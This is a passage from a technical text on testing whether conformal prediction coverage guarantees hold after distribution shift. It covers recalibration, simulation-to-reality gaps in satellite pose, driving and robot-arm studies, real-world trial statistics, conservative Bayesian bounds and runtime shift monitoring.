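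If the distance is correct, coverage can fall below the bound only through sampling error, so the experiment mainly tests the estimate of the distance. Fayyazi and colleagues estimated it from how often the model solves the questions, how much its responses vary in length, and how many words the questions share with the calibration problems. These features can miss differences that affect the scores, and then the true bound is lower than the stated one. Measuring how often the model solves the questions also requires the correct answers, which make the bound unnecessary.

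The exact figures also need some caution, because elsewhere in the paper the target for school mathematics is 84% and the coverage is 83.8%, apparently for the same model at the same stage of training.

### What a test on a second population establishes

A large coverage shortfall on a second population is strong evidence that the guarantee does not carry over from the first. The shortfall measures the loss for that pair of populations but does not predict the loss at a third site, which may differ from the first in other ways.

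A good result is even harder to generalise. Lee repeated the supply-chain experiment on data from one year earlier, training on records from 2018, calibrating on the first half of 2019 and testing on the second half. No task lost more than 2 points of coverage. Three of the tasks had lost more than 70 points in 2020, although an engineer could reasonably have concluded from the 2019 results that the thresholds remain valid from one half-year to the next.

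The outcome can also vary between models trained on the same data. For the shipping point, average coverage after July was 73%, but the median model had 90%, because most models kept their coverage and a few failed badly. Engineers therefore have to test the particular model they intend to install.

The best evidence about a new site comes from labelled cases at that site, and a few are enough to detect a severe failure. If the kidney models had 25% coverage in Boston, about 5 out of 20 prediction sets would contain the true label. With 90% coverage, the chance of fewer than 13 out of 20 containing it would be less than 1 in 2,000. Smaller losses require more cases. For example, detecting a drop from 90% to 84% with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 180 independent cases.

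### Recalibrating on data from the new site

If coverage at a new site is too low, engineers can compute a new threshold from labelled examples collected there, without changing the model. The guarantee then holds again if these examples are exchangeable with the inputs that follow.

Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 images from the two new clinics, and coverage returned to its target. They drew these images from the collection they also used for testing, which came from a small number of slides. The result therefore shows that recalibration works for further images from that collection, but it provides little evidence about slides from new patients.

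In the pancreatic cancer study, 37 labelled TCGA samples were enough to bring average coverage to 98.4% for the 95% target, but 61% of the remaining tumours no longer got a single answer and had to go to an expert. For a target of 80%, coverage was 89.3% and only 7% of tumours needed an expert. Yasar and colleagues therefore recommend a target between 80% and 90%, with expert review of the unclear cases.

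Recalibration cannot make a bad model informative. In Boston, the kidney models ranked patients barely better than chance. Suppose a model has no information about individual patients and 23.7% of them have the disease. To reach 90% coverage, it can give the single label "no disease" to at most 42% of patients and must give everyone else both labels.

The newly labelled cases also have to be representative of those the system will be used on. In the smartphone dataset, a biopsy had confirmed the diagnosis for 58% of the lesions, including all the cancers. If a clinic recalibrated only on biopsied lesions, suspicious ones would be overrepresented, and the threshold might be wrong for the rest. Labelling every lesion avoids this but costs more, and it has to be done at every site. Mehrtens and colleagues consider this a potentially very large burden, especially if each group of patients needs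 its own calibration set. They also ask whether such data would be better used to improve the model.

Engineers can first use the new labels to measure the old threshold's coverage and see whether they need to recalibrate. If they do, they can use the same examples to set a new threshold, but they need fresh labeled examples to check its coverage.

A new threshold can also become outdated. The supply-chain models learned from records before the pandemic, but Lee calibrated them on records from its first months, in effect recalibrating them for the new conditions. Coverage stayed close to or above 90% on most tasks until July, and then three of the eight tasks failed almost completely.

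## Evidence from simulation

Testing on a second population requires data from it, but some situations are too rare or too dangerous to record, such as a child crossing the road in front of a test car in fog. Engineers can instead test whether the guard reacts by using a simulator, a program that computes what the car's sensors would record and how the car would move. But simulated images are themselves a shifted population, so results on them apply to the road only if the simulator is realistic in the respects that affect the guard's behavior.

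### What a simulator provides

Testing a guard requires many model errors, and simulation makes them easier to find because engineers can render hundreds of foggy images without waiting for fog. They can also repeat the test after every software change. Road testing alone is too slow for the rarest events. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a system would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers.

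Simulated images also come with true answers. A program that draws a pedestrian 31 metres ahead records the distance, so engineers can measure coverage without anyone labelling the images. This avoids careless labelling errors, but the labels can still follow a wrong convention, such as classing riders of electric scooters as cyclists.

A third advantage is that engineers can rerun a scene with a single change. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests for the CARLA simulator, pairs each route that contains something unfamiliar with an ordinary route at the same place and with the same traffic, so any difference in driving comes from the unfamiliar element. Engineers could similarly test a guard by thickening the fog in one street scene until the detector fails. They may need several runs at each step, because repeating the same test gives different outcomes in some simulators. *Fail2Drive*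 does not argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

### From virtual tests to open roads

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four settings for testing a machine learning component. The comparison is expert judgement and includes no measurements:

| Setting | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual | Full control of conditions, accidents without risk, repeatable, possible early in development, easy to trace faults | Unrealistic inputs and sensor models, heavy computing, no bumps, wet surfaces or temperature changes |
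| Hardware-in-the-loop: the system's real computer receives simulated inputs | Much the same control, little or no risk, builds trust in the hardware, users can take part | Some inputs still unrealistic, users may behave differently than on the road |
| Test track | Real inputs, unexpected events possible, low risk to others | Less control, much harder to repeat, harder to trace faults |
| Open-world trials | Real inputs, unexpected events possible | No control, more risk to others, hard to repeat and to trace faults |

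The source of the images matters most when testing a confidence measure. In software simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests, a program renders the images, so the nonconformity scores are for rendered images even if the computer is real. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can still show that a guard responds too slowly on the car's own computer. A test track provides real light and a real lens, but the engineers choose the scenes. Only open-world trials sample the inputs the guarantee covers, and they yield few errors.

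Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves on simulated and on real inputs. They found that a label such as "hardware-in-the-loop" does not specify which parts of a test are simulated, so they classified six parts separately, including the scene, the sensing and the vehicle's motion. Sensing was fully simulated in 93 of the studies and real in 19.

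Unrealistic images can also make a guard look better than it is. Bloomfield and colleagues mention simulators with blocky objects, moving trees and pedestrians who walk unrealistically fast. These flaws may trigger a guard that detects unfamiliar inputs. The guard then seems to catch the detector's errors in simulated fog, although it might miss the same errors in real fog.

### Calibrating on renderings of a satellite

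Two studies from November 2026 measured how well a guarantee calibrated on simulated images holds for photographs. Both used SPEED+, a public dataset with 59,960 renderings of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a physical mockup. The photographs are either "Lightbox" images, with diffuse light like sunlight reflected from the Earth, or "Sunlamp" images, with a direct beam that causes glare and strong reflections.

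Chenni and colleagues trained a network on renderings to locate 11 known points on the satellite. To compute the nonconformity score, they multiply each point's error in pixels by the network's confidence in that point and take the largest of the 11 results. The calibrated threshold defines a disk around each predicted point, with a radius equal to the threshold divided by the confidence in that point. The prediction set contains every pose that puts all 11 points inside their disks. If no pose does, the set is empty, which a guard can detect.

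They calibrated this method on renderings and measured its coverage on the photographs. They then repeated the test with calibration images that a second network, CycleGAN, had altered to look like the photographs:

| Chosen level | Lightbox, renderings | Lightbox, altered renderings | Sunlamp, renderings | Sunlamp, altered renderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
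| 90% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 87.9% |

At the 90% level, ordinary renderings gave too little coverage on both groups of photographs. Many of the failures were silent, meaning that the prediction set contained poses but not the true one. On Sunlamp images, 18.1% of all prediction sets failed silently and another 15.9% were empty. At the 80% level, silent failures rose to about 41% on both groups.

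Yet at the 95% level the same method passed on both. According to the table, about 86% of the Lightbox scores and 95% of the Sunlamp scores fall between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the synthetic scores, a range that by definition holds only a quarter of the synthetic scores themselves. The network is apparently a little wrong on nearly every photograph, so very small scores are rare, but few photographs score higher than the largest synthetic scores. Nearly all the photographs therefore score above the 70th-percentile threshold but below the 95th, so only the higher threshold covers them.

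Engineers should measure coverage at many levels, including ones they do not plan to use, because a large deviation at any of them shows that scores on renderings and Sunlamp images differ. An engineer who tested only the 95% level might conclude that calibrating on renderings is safe. But coverage on Sunlamp images drops by 31 points between the 95% and 90% levels, so even a guard that uses only the 95% level has little margin for error. With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold meant for 95% could easily have a true coverage of 93.6% on renderings, two standard deviations below the target, and its coverage on Sunlamp images might then be far below 95%.

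### Making the renderings look real

Altering the calibration images works because a satellite's pose depends on its geometry, not its surface appearance. If the second network changes only textures and lighting, the label of each rendering stays correct. Training this network needs photographs but no labels. Chenni and colleagues tried two such networks, CycleGAN and DUNIT, and coverage differed between them by at most half a percentage point. At the 90% level, coverage was between 92% and 94% on both groups of photographs, and silent failures fell to about 3%.

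This is a large improvement, but the table also shows that the altered renderings do not reproduce the real scores. If they did, coverage at the 70% level would be close to 70%, but it was 92.1% on Lightbox images. The altered images seem to be harder for the network than most photographs. Chenni and colleagues suggest that the artificial glare hides some of the points. Calibrating on these images raises the threshold, which makes the disks larger. In two example photographs at the 90% level, the median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

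Larger disks would raise coverage whatever made them larger, so the result is weak evidence that the altered images are realistic. The procedure did find a safe threshold without labelled photographs. Multiplying the old threshold by some factor could not do this, because nobody would know what factor to use. However, the photographs used to train CycleGAN and DUNIT came from the same two groups as the test photographs, and a real mission may have no pictures of its target in the right light beforehand. The photographs also show a mockup in a laboratory, so the study does not measure coverage in orbit.

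### A second result on the same images

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, found a much larger loss with a simpler network that estimates the satellite's position and orientation directly from the image. A cone around the predicted orientation, calibrated on 1,000 renderings, should contain the true orientation in 90% of cases. For the better versions of the network, it did so in 89% to 91% of new renderings, but in only 21% to 38% of the Lightbox photographs and 9% to 15% of the Sunlamp photographs.

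The cone gave no warning of any of these failures. It is centred on the prediction and has the same width for every image, so it is never empty and never widens.

The satellite's distances match between renderings and photographs, so Dolgov attributes the loss to lighting. The rendering program uses a fast approximate formula for light on foil and metal, and it does not reproduce the highlights, hard shadows and overexposed pixels of the real images. Dolgov tried to prepare the network by randomly varying brightness, contrast, blur and glare during training. The better versions of this training reduced the orientation error on Lightbox images in all three runs but had no clear effect on Sunlamp images. Such training relies on a guess about how the simulator is wrong, and these variations mostly imitated gentle changes of light, which were closer to the Lightbox conditions than to the Sunlamp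 ones.

Two differences largely explain why the studies disagree at the 90% level. First, Dolgov's network was far less accurate on photographs. Its median orientation error was 40 to 53 degrees on Lightbox images and 64 to 88 degrees on Sunlamp images, so a cone reaching about 30 degrees from its centre has to miss the true orientation in most of them. Chenni and colleagues' median error with altered calibration images was between 1 and 3 degrees. Second, their disks grow when the network is less confident, which makes up for some of the added error, while Dolgov's cone stays the same size. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. At the 70% level, Chenni and colleagues' coverage on Sunlamp images was even lower than Dolgov's, so the comparison also depends on the level chosen.

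The simulation-to-reality gap for a confidence measure therefore depends on the network, the score and the chosen level as well as the simulator. Engineers who replace the detector have to measure the gap again, even if they keep the simulator.

Coverage also needs to be read together with the size of the prediction set. Dolgov's least accurate networks covered 83% to 85% of Sunlamp orientations, close to the target rate, but their cones contained about four fifths of all possible orientations. Average coverage can hide differences between near and far targets. With one of the better versions, the prediction region for the satellite's position contained the true position for 58% of the nearest fifth of Sunlamp targets but only 0.1% of the farthest fifth.

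### Predicting failures in a driving simulator

Researchers had tested guards in driving simulators well before these studies. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests whether a steering network's uncertainty rises before the car leaves the road. The best guard in the study was an ensemble of 50 networks trained from different random starting points. The ensemble measures uncertainty by how much the networks' steering commands differ, and it has no coverage guarantee.

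The researchers needed many failures, so they produced 265 in two ways. They drove a simulated car, whose network had learned to steer only in sunshine, through rain, snow, fog and darkness. They also deliberately introduced faults when training other networks, which sometimes made the car leave the road in good weather. The guard raised an alarm when uncertainty exceeded a threshold set from sunny laps.

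The ensemble achieved an F3 score of 94%. This score combines recall, the share of failures that the guard predicted, with precision, the share of alarms that were justified:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

The F3 score counts a missed failure nine times as much as a false alarm, so a method can score fairly high despite many false alarms. The ensemble had 96% precision and 94% recall, but another method in the study scored 76% with 92% recall and 37% precision, so nearly two thirds of its alarms were false. Precision would also be lower in ordinary driving, where failures are much rarer than in this test.

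The 94% is an average over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure. The score was 84% at three seconds, which earlier work considered enough time to prevent a failure at the simulated car's speed of 30 mph. Grewal and colleagues left tests on physical vehicles to future work.

Later work from the same group gives reason for caution about such results. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving tests in simulation and with a small physical car on an indoor track. They also tried two mixtures. In one, the physical car drove on simulated sensor data. In the other, it used real sensor data with virtual elements, such as obstacles, blended in. They tested a network that steers by camera and a modular system that uses a depth sensor. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash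 or off the road:

| Test | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, blended data | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Simulation thus produced some failures that did not occur in reality and missed some that did. When given the true positions of the obstacles, the modular system completed every run both in simulation and in reality, so its real failures came from perception. There were few runs. A difference as large as the one on the camera network's hard course would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but the other two differences could more plausibly be due to chance.

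The experiment didn't include a guard, but it matters for guards because a simulation can't test whether a guard would have predicted a failure that never occurs in the simulation. The results also suggest that using a real vehicle adds little to a test of a camera-based confidence measure if the images are still simulated. Blending virtual obstacles into real images looks more promising, although the detector's score for a virtual pedestrian still depends on how well the program draws the pedestrian.

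### A guarantee tested only in simulation

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) built a guard for robot arms that follow spoken or written instructions. The robot's network proposes several actions, a scoring step picks one, and the guard allows or blocks it. The guard uses conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits how often a chosen harm occurs, in this case pressing too hard on an object.

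Without the guard, 8.6% of the simulated actions were unsafe. With the guard set to a 5% limit, the robot carried out 78% of its actions, and typically 2.7% of these were unsafe. The unsafe rate stayed within the limit in 86% of random splits of the data. The guarantee is about the average rate, so some splits can exceed the limit without contradicting it.

The proof also has a gap that is hard to detect in simulation. The threshold rule limits the share of all decisions that are both carried out and unsafe, but the theorem is about the share of carried-out actions that are unsafe. If the robot carries out 78% of its actions, a 5% limit on the first share allows up to 6.4% of the carried-out actions to be unsafe.

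The guard worked fairly well under several changes inside the simulator, such as new objects and a different set of tasks, where the typical unsafe share stayed between 3.8% and 4.4%. It failed when the researchers added more random noise to the proposed actions than the calibration data contained. The unsafe share rose to 8.7%, and the guard blocked 16% of actions, down from 22%.

None of these changes tests whether the results transfer to a real robot. Even the definition of "unsafe" comes from the simulator. Singh and colleagues set a force limit for each task by replaying expert demonstrations in simulation and recording the contact forces. The limits range from 50 newtons for several objects to 260 newtons for butter. When they applied the 50-newton limit to every task, 45% of actions counted as unsafe. If a real gripper produces different forces, the simulated labels are wrong even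 though the simulator computes them exactly. The researchers call the transfer of these limits the central open question and state that their guarantees apply only to simulation.

### When a simulated result counts

Some assumptions are supposed to hold for any input, so a single simulated counterexample refutes them. If an attribution-based measure assumes that its attributions add up to the change in the model's output, one rendered image where they don't shows that the assumption is false, however artificial the image looks. A simulated scene can also refute the claim that a threshold set in clear weather works in all weather, if the claim covers simulated weather.

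The guarantee assumes that the calibration images are exchangeable with real images from the road. Low coverage in simulated fog is a reason to doubt this assumption, but the simulator could be the cause, as with the small car that left the track only on simulated sensor data. Engineers should therefore look for the same failure in a few labelled real images before they redesign the guard.

Good coverage in simulation is harder to interpret. Suppose the car's engineers calibrate on real images, then measure 91% coverage on 10,000 rendered foggy scenes. The standard deviation of this figure is only 0.3 percentage points, and rendering more scenes would reduce it further. But the difference between simulated and real fog could cause an error of 20 points or more, which more scenes would not reduce.

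The 91% applies to real fog only if true labels get similar scores in simulated and real fog, whether or not the images look alike. To check this, the engineers need labelled images of real fog. With 200 independent ones, they could measure coverage directly to within about four percentage points and would hardly need the simulation for that condition. Checking the total variation bound would also require labelled images of real fog.

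Neither more realistic-looking images nor better performance in simulation removes the problem. When Dolgov gave one version of the network more training images and more detailed image features, its orientation error fell by 38% on renderings but by only 3% on Sunlamp photographs. Published checks of simulators often leave out safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 132 compared simulation directly with reality. While 107 studies included measures of sensing or perception, only 34 reported safety outcomes.

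Engineers can partly avoid the circularity by checking the simulator where real data are plentiful. They could recreate real drives in clear weather and light rain, compare the scores of true labels in matching real and simulated images, and then use the simulator for dense fog. This assumes that the simulator is about as accurate in dense fog as in the conditions they checked, an assumption that can fail, as the satellite images show. At the 90% level, calibrating on renderings lowered coverage by about 10 percentage points on the diffusely lit Lightbox images and 24 on the directly lit Sunlamp images, so a check in diffuse light alone would have badly underestimated the loss in direct light.

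Real images taken at several fog densities would show whether the gap between simulated and real results widens as the fog thickens. If it does, the engineers should not rely on simulated results for fog denser than any they have checked. If the gap stays small, they can use simulation for densities between those with real data, and correct the estimate using trials that pair each simulated run with a real one.

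## Evidence from trials in the real world

Trials on real roads use the car's own sensors and sample the inputs that the guarantee covers, including conditions that nobody thought to list.

A trial also includes feedback between the system and its surroundings. On the road, a detector's answers affect which image it sees next, which doesn't happen when engineers run it on stored images. If the guard hands over late, the car gets closer to the pedestrian, and a pedestrian who sees the car slow down may start to cross. The system's behaviour can therefore move its inputs away from the calibration data, even if the streets and the weather stay the same.

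Engineers have little control over real-world trials and few chances to repeat a test. Failures are also rare if the system works well, and it is sometimes unclear whether one occurred.

### When the true answer is uncertain

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains why it is difficult to check the decisions of a safety monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned movements. If the monitor allows a movement and nothing interrupts it, the recordings show whether it was safe. If the monitor intervenes, the car does not complete the planned movement, and a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers therefore have to reconstruct what the car and the other road users would have done, and the result depends on their model of road users.

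Coverage on the road is less affected, because braking doesn't change whether the object ahead is a cyclist. In a hospital, a prediction can change the label. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER, a neural network that warns nurses when an emergency patient may soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses conformal prediction to flag patients unlike those in its training data as "indeterminate". The researchers counted patients as septic only if, among other criteria, doctors ordered a blood culture and gave antibiotics for at least four days. A warning that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore make the patient more likely to be counted as septic, and the warning as correct.

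Whether an alarm was false can also be disputed. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians reviewed 50 false alarms from a later version of COMPOSER. Both agreed that in 31 cases doctors had reason to suspect a bacterial infection at the time. The alarms were still wrong by the study's definition of sepsis, but many would have been useful to a doctor.

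In a silent trial, researchers record a model's predictions without showing them to anyone, so the predictions can't influence the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. Engineers can test a car the same way by letting a person drive while the detector and the guard run in the background. But a silent trial can't replace a live one, because it doesn't test how the system's output affects what happens next.

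Counting handovers is easier than finding the true answers, but it is weaker evidence of how well the guard works. California requires companies that test automated cars to report each disengagement, in which the human driver takes over. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the best manufacturer's rate fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. They list possible reasons besides better technology, including easier roads, drivers who had come to trust the car, and a changed threshold for automatic disengagements. If a company makes its guard less sensitive, the rate of automatic disengagements falls, but the guard also catches fewer errors.

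### How many trials without a failure

Suppose the car has probability p of acting on a wrong answer without warning in each encounter with another road user, and that encounters are independent. The chance of no such failure in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This is 5% when np is about 3. So if engineers see no failures in n encounters, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. They need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to support a bound of one in a thousand, and about three million for one in a million.

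A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 4,700 encounters. Good systems often fail a test that allows no failures. A car that fails once in 2,000 encounters on average fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. A car that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

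Demonstrating a low rate of road deaths takes an impractical amount of driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013, about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe would require 275 million miles of driving without a fatal event.

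The rule counts independent encounters, but video frames are not independent, so a thousand frames of one pedestrian are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a pedestrian-tracking program that detected about 76% of pedestrians' appearances in a set of test videos, yet lost track of 22% of the individual pedestrians for most of a video. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the program would lose hardly anyone for that long.

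The 95% confidence level means that a car with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible different failure rates were before the trial.

### Combining trials with earlier evidence

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the results of the trial. When there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which engineers can rarely justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues apply it to automated cars, engineers state only a goal ε for the failure rate, their confidence θ that the system meets it, and a floor, which is the lowest failure rate they consider possible. Many priors fit these statements, and the method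 uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the trial.

If the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, and the trial produces no failures, the worst prior contains only two possible rates. The system has rate ε with probability θ, and otherwise its rate is just above p. These are the two cases that failure-free operation has the most trouble telling apart. The confidence after n encounters is then

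θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the car's engineers want 95% confidence that it fails in at most one encounter in a thousand, and their goal was one in 10,000. The formula gives these requirements:

| Confidence before the trial that the car meets the goal | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method needs far fewer encounters than the 3/n rule when prior confidence is high, and more when it is low. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for road deaths. With a goal a hundred times stricter than the human rate, the car needs 69 million miles at 90% prior confidence and 476 million at 10%, compared with 275 million under the 3/n rule.

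The last row of the table shows how much of the result can come from the prior. With 90% prior confidence, the trial only has to raise confidence by five percentage points. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the engineers' only stated belief about lower rates is that the rate can't be below the floor.

### Where the prior can be challenged

The method takes the engineers' stated beliefs as true and is conservative only about what those beliefs leave open, so a critic should first ask where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the track record of similar systems and the verification of simple safety subsystems that need no machine learning. A confidence measure that depends on a neural network's output is harder to verify in this way. If its engineers base the 90% on held-out tests or simulation, they are assuming that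 those inputs resemble the ones encountered on the road, which the trial should help to establish.

The floor has almost no effect when there are no failures, but a large effect after one. In the example with 90% prior confidence, a single failure raises the number of encounters required from 830 to about 7,700 if the floor is one in a million, and to about 14,600 if it is one in a billion. Under the worst prior, a car that meets the goal would then almost never fail, so even one failure is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

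Engineers also have to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad compare assessments that separate a monitor's false alarms from its missed dangers with assessments that only count failures. Without any failures, the results are identical. After one failure, the separate count can require about a thousand times as many further successes. If the engineers have set a minimum failure rate only for the two kinds combined, confidence drops to zero and never recovers, because their beliefs allow that a good monitor never misses a danger, and one miss would rule out such a monitor. Merging the two kinds to be cautious can therefore make an engineer too optimistic.

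Salako and Muhammad assume that engineers are unsure whether the outcome of each decision is independent of the previous one. Under this assumption, confidence first rises as failure-free decisions accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero. It falls because a long run without failures could also mean that the monitor has met only easy conditions, and this explanation becomes more plausible as the run gets longer.

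A change of place or software weakens the evidence too. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatal event and then moves to another. If the engineers are certain the second city is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further miles there. If they are 99% sure, they need 19 million, and if 80% sure, 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new software version that engineers believe is no worse than the old one. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such a belief for machine learning components, whose behaviour after retraining is hard to explain. They expect each version to need some road testing of its own.

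### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

Trials can also show how far simulated results are off. SureSim, a method by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimates how often a robot succeeds at its task by combining many simulated runs with a few real ones. It is an application of prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a small set of reliable measurements to correct a large set of cheap predictions. For each real trial, the researchers recreate the same situation in the simulator. The estimate is

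average of the simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 92% of a large number of simulated runs. In the cases run both in simulation and in the real world, it succeeds in 90% of the simulated trials and 80% of the real ones. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points in these paired cases, so the corrected estimate is 92% − 10% = 82%. This is higher than the 80% from the real trials alone because the robot's simulated success rate was lower in the paired cases than overall, which suggests they were slightly harder than average.

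The estimate's precision depends on whether the robot fails in the same cases in simulation and in reality. Suppose there are 100 pairs and enough simulated runs to make their sampling error negligible. If every simulated failure is also a real failure, the difference is −1 in ten pairs and 0 in the rest, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 4 points from real trials alone. If real and simulated failures are unrelated, the standard deviation rises to 5 points, and the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator.

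Badithela and colleagues observed both situations with a robot arm picking up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 pairs and gave credit for partial successes. For one control program, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and SureSim needed more than 25% fewer real trials to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out one difficult starting position from the second program's trials, the correlation fell to about zero and the reduction disappeared. Adding simulated runs narrows the interval only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the average difference remains. In the second case, the interval had practically stopped shrinking after 500 additional simulated runs.

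SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials and any simulator, however bad, but they require random sampling. Researchers must draw the situations independently from the range of conditions the claim is about, and choose at random which of them to test in reality. The experiments met these requirements only approximately. The real objects came from a collection of about 120, while the additional simulated objects came from libraries of computer models, after the researchers removed models without a real counterpart.

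To estimate coverage this way, engineers would score each case as 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 if it doesn't. They would have to draw real encounters at random from the car's intended use, label them, rebuild each one in the simulator, and run the same detector with the same threshold on both versions. The result would be the average coverage of that threshold. The method would save trials only if the prediction sets tend to miss the true answer in the same encounters in the simulator as in the real world, so a simulator with the right average coverage could still be useless for this purpose.

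The method offers little help with rare silent failures. If the real and simulated results agree in 300 out of 300 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 1% of encounters by the 3/n rule, and each disagreement could be a real failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Engineers need about 3,000 pairs to rule out more than one such failure in a thousand encounters, and adding simulated runs doesn't reduce that number.

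### Records from live use

COMPOSER is one of the better documented cases of conformal prediction in live use. Before two emergency departments in San Diego began using it, physicians reviewed its output in a silent trial, and the developers repeatedly adjusted the algorithm in response. These adjustments probably improved the warnings, but they also made the silent trial part of development instead of an independent test.

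In the first five months of live use, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model based on the preceding period predicted 11.4%, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The result is encouraging for the warning system as a whole but provides hardly any evidence about the conformal part, because mortality could fall even if the "indeterminate" flag picked out the wrong patients. The later version, which also uses clinical notes, detected 71% of sepsis cases in live use and 72% in earlier records, but these figures do not measure coverage.

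Other medical work has not reached live use. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, a prostate cancer study, lists the lack of a prospective trial as a limitation.

The Washington Post has used conformal prediction on election nights. The newspaper began testing its model in the 2019 Virginia elections, according to Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020). Its published software, *elex-live-model*, compares the votes counted so far with an earlier election, uses demographic data to estimate the outstanding votes, and computes the uncertainty with conformal prediction. For the 2024 election, Cherian, Bronner and Candès combined this approach with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data (*Election modeling in 2024*).

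Elections avoid some of the problems of hospital trials. A forecast can't change votes that people have already cast, and the final count later gives the true result for every county. Exchangeability is still doubtful, because counties that report early may differ from those that report late. Counties also tend to swing together, so one election night provides far fewer independent trials than there are counties. Axios reports that during the 2020 Texas primary the model alerted the newsroom to Joe Biden's advantage among the uncounted ballots while Bernie Sanders was still ahead. Biden won, but one correct call is almost no evidence about coverage. Measuring coverage would require comparing the intervals from many election nights with the final counts.

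Published comparisons of chosen and observed coverage in live use are hard to find, although companies and hospitals may have made unpublished ones. The SureSim hardware trials measured task success, and the COMPOSER studies measured accuracy and patient outcomes. A silent trial as large as the one at Great Ormond Street would be large enough for such a comparison. With 1,052 independent cases and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage would have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. But even if the trial found no silent failures, the upper bound on their rate would be about 0.3%.

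## Checking the assumptions during operation

Tests, simulations and trials all describe inputs that a system received before some date, and this evidence no longer applies when the inputs change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital replacing an imaging scanner and a camera lens degrading. True labels usually arrive late or not at all, so a loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. Engineers therefore also need a monitor that checks the assumptions while the system runs.

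A simple monitor would compare each week's scores with the calibration scores, using a standard statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the weekly tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Dividing the 5% among the tests would correct this, but *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that it also makes real changes harder to detect. Conformal test martingales instead limit the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime, however often engineers check the result.

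### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale tracks the money of an imaginary gambler in a game that is fair as long as the data are exchangeable. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes the procedure, which for the car looks like this:

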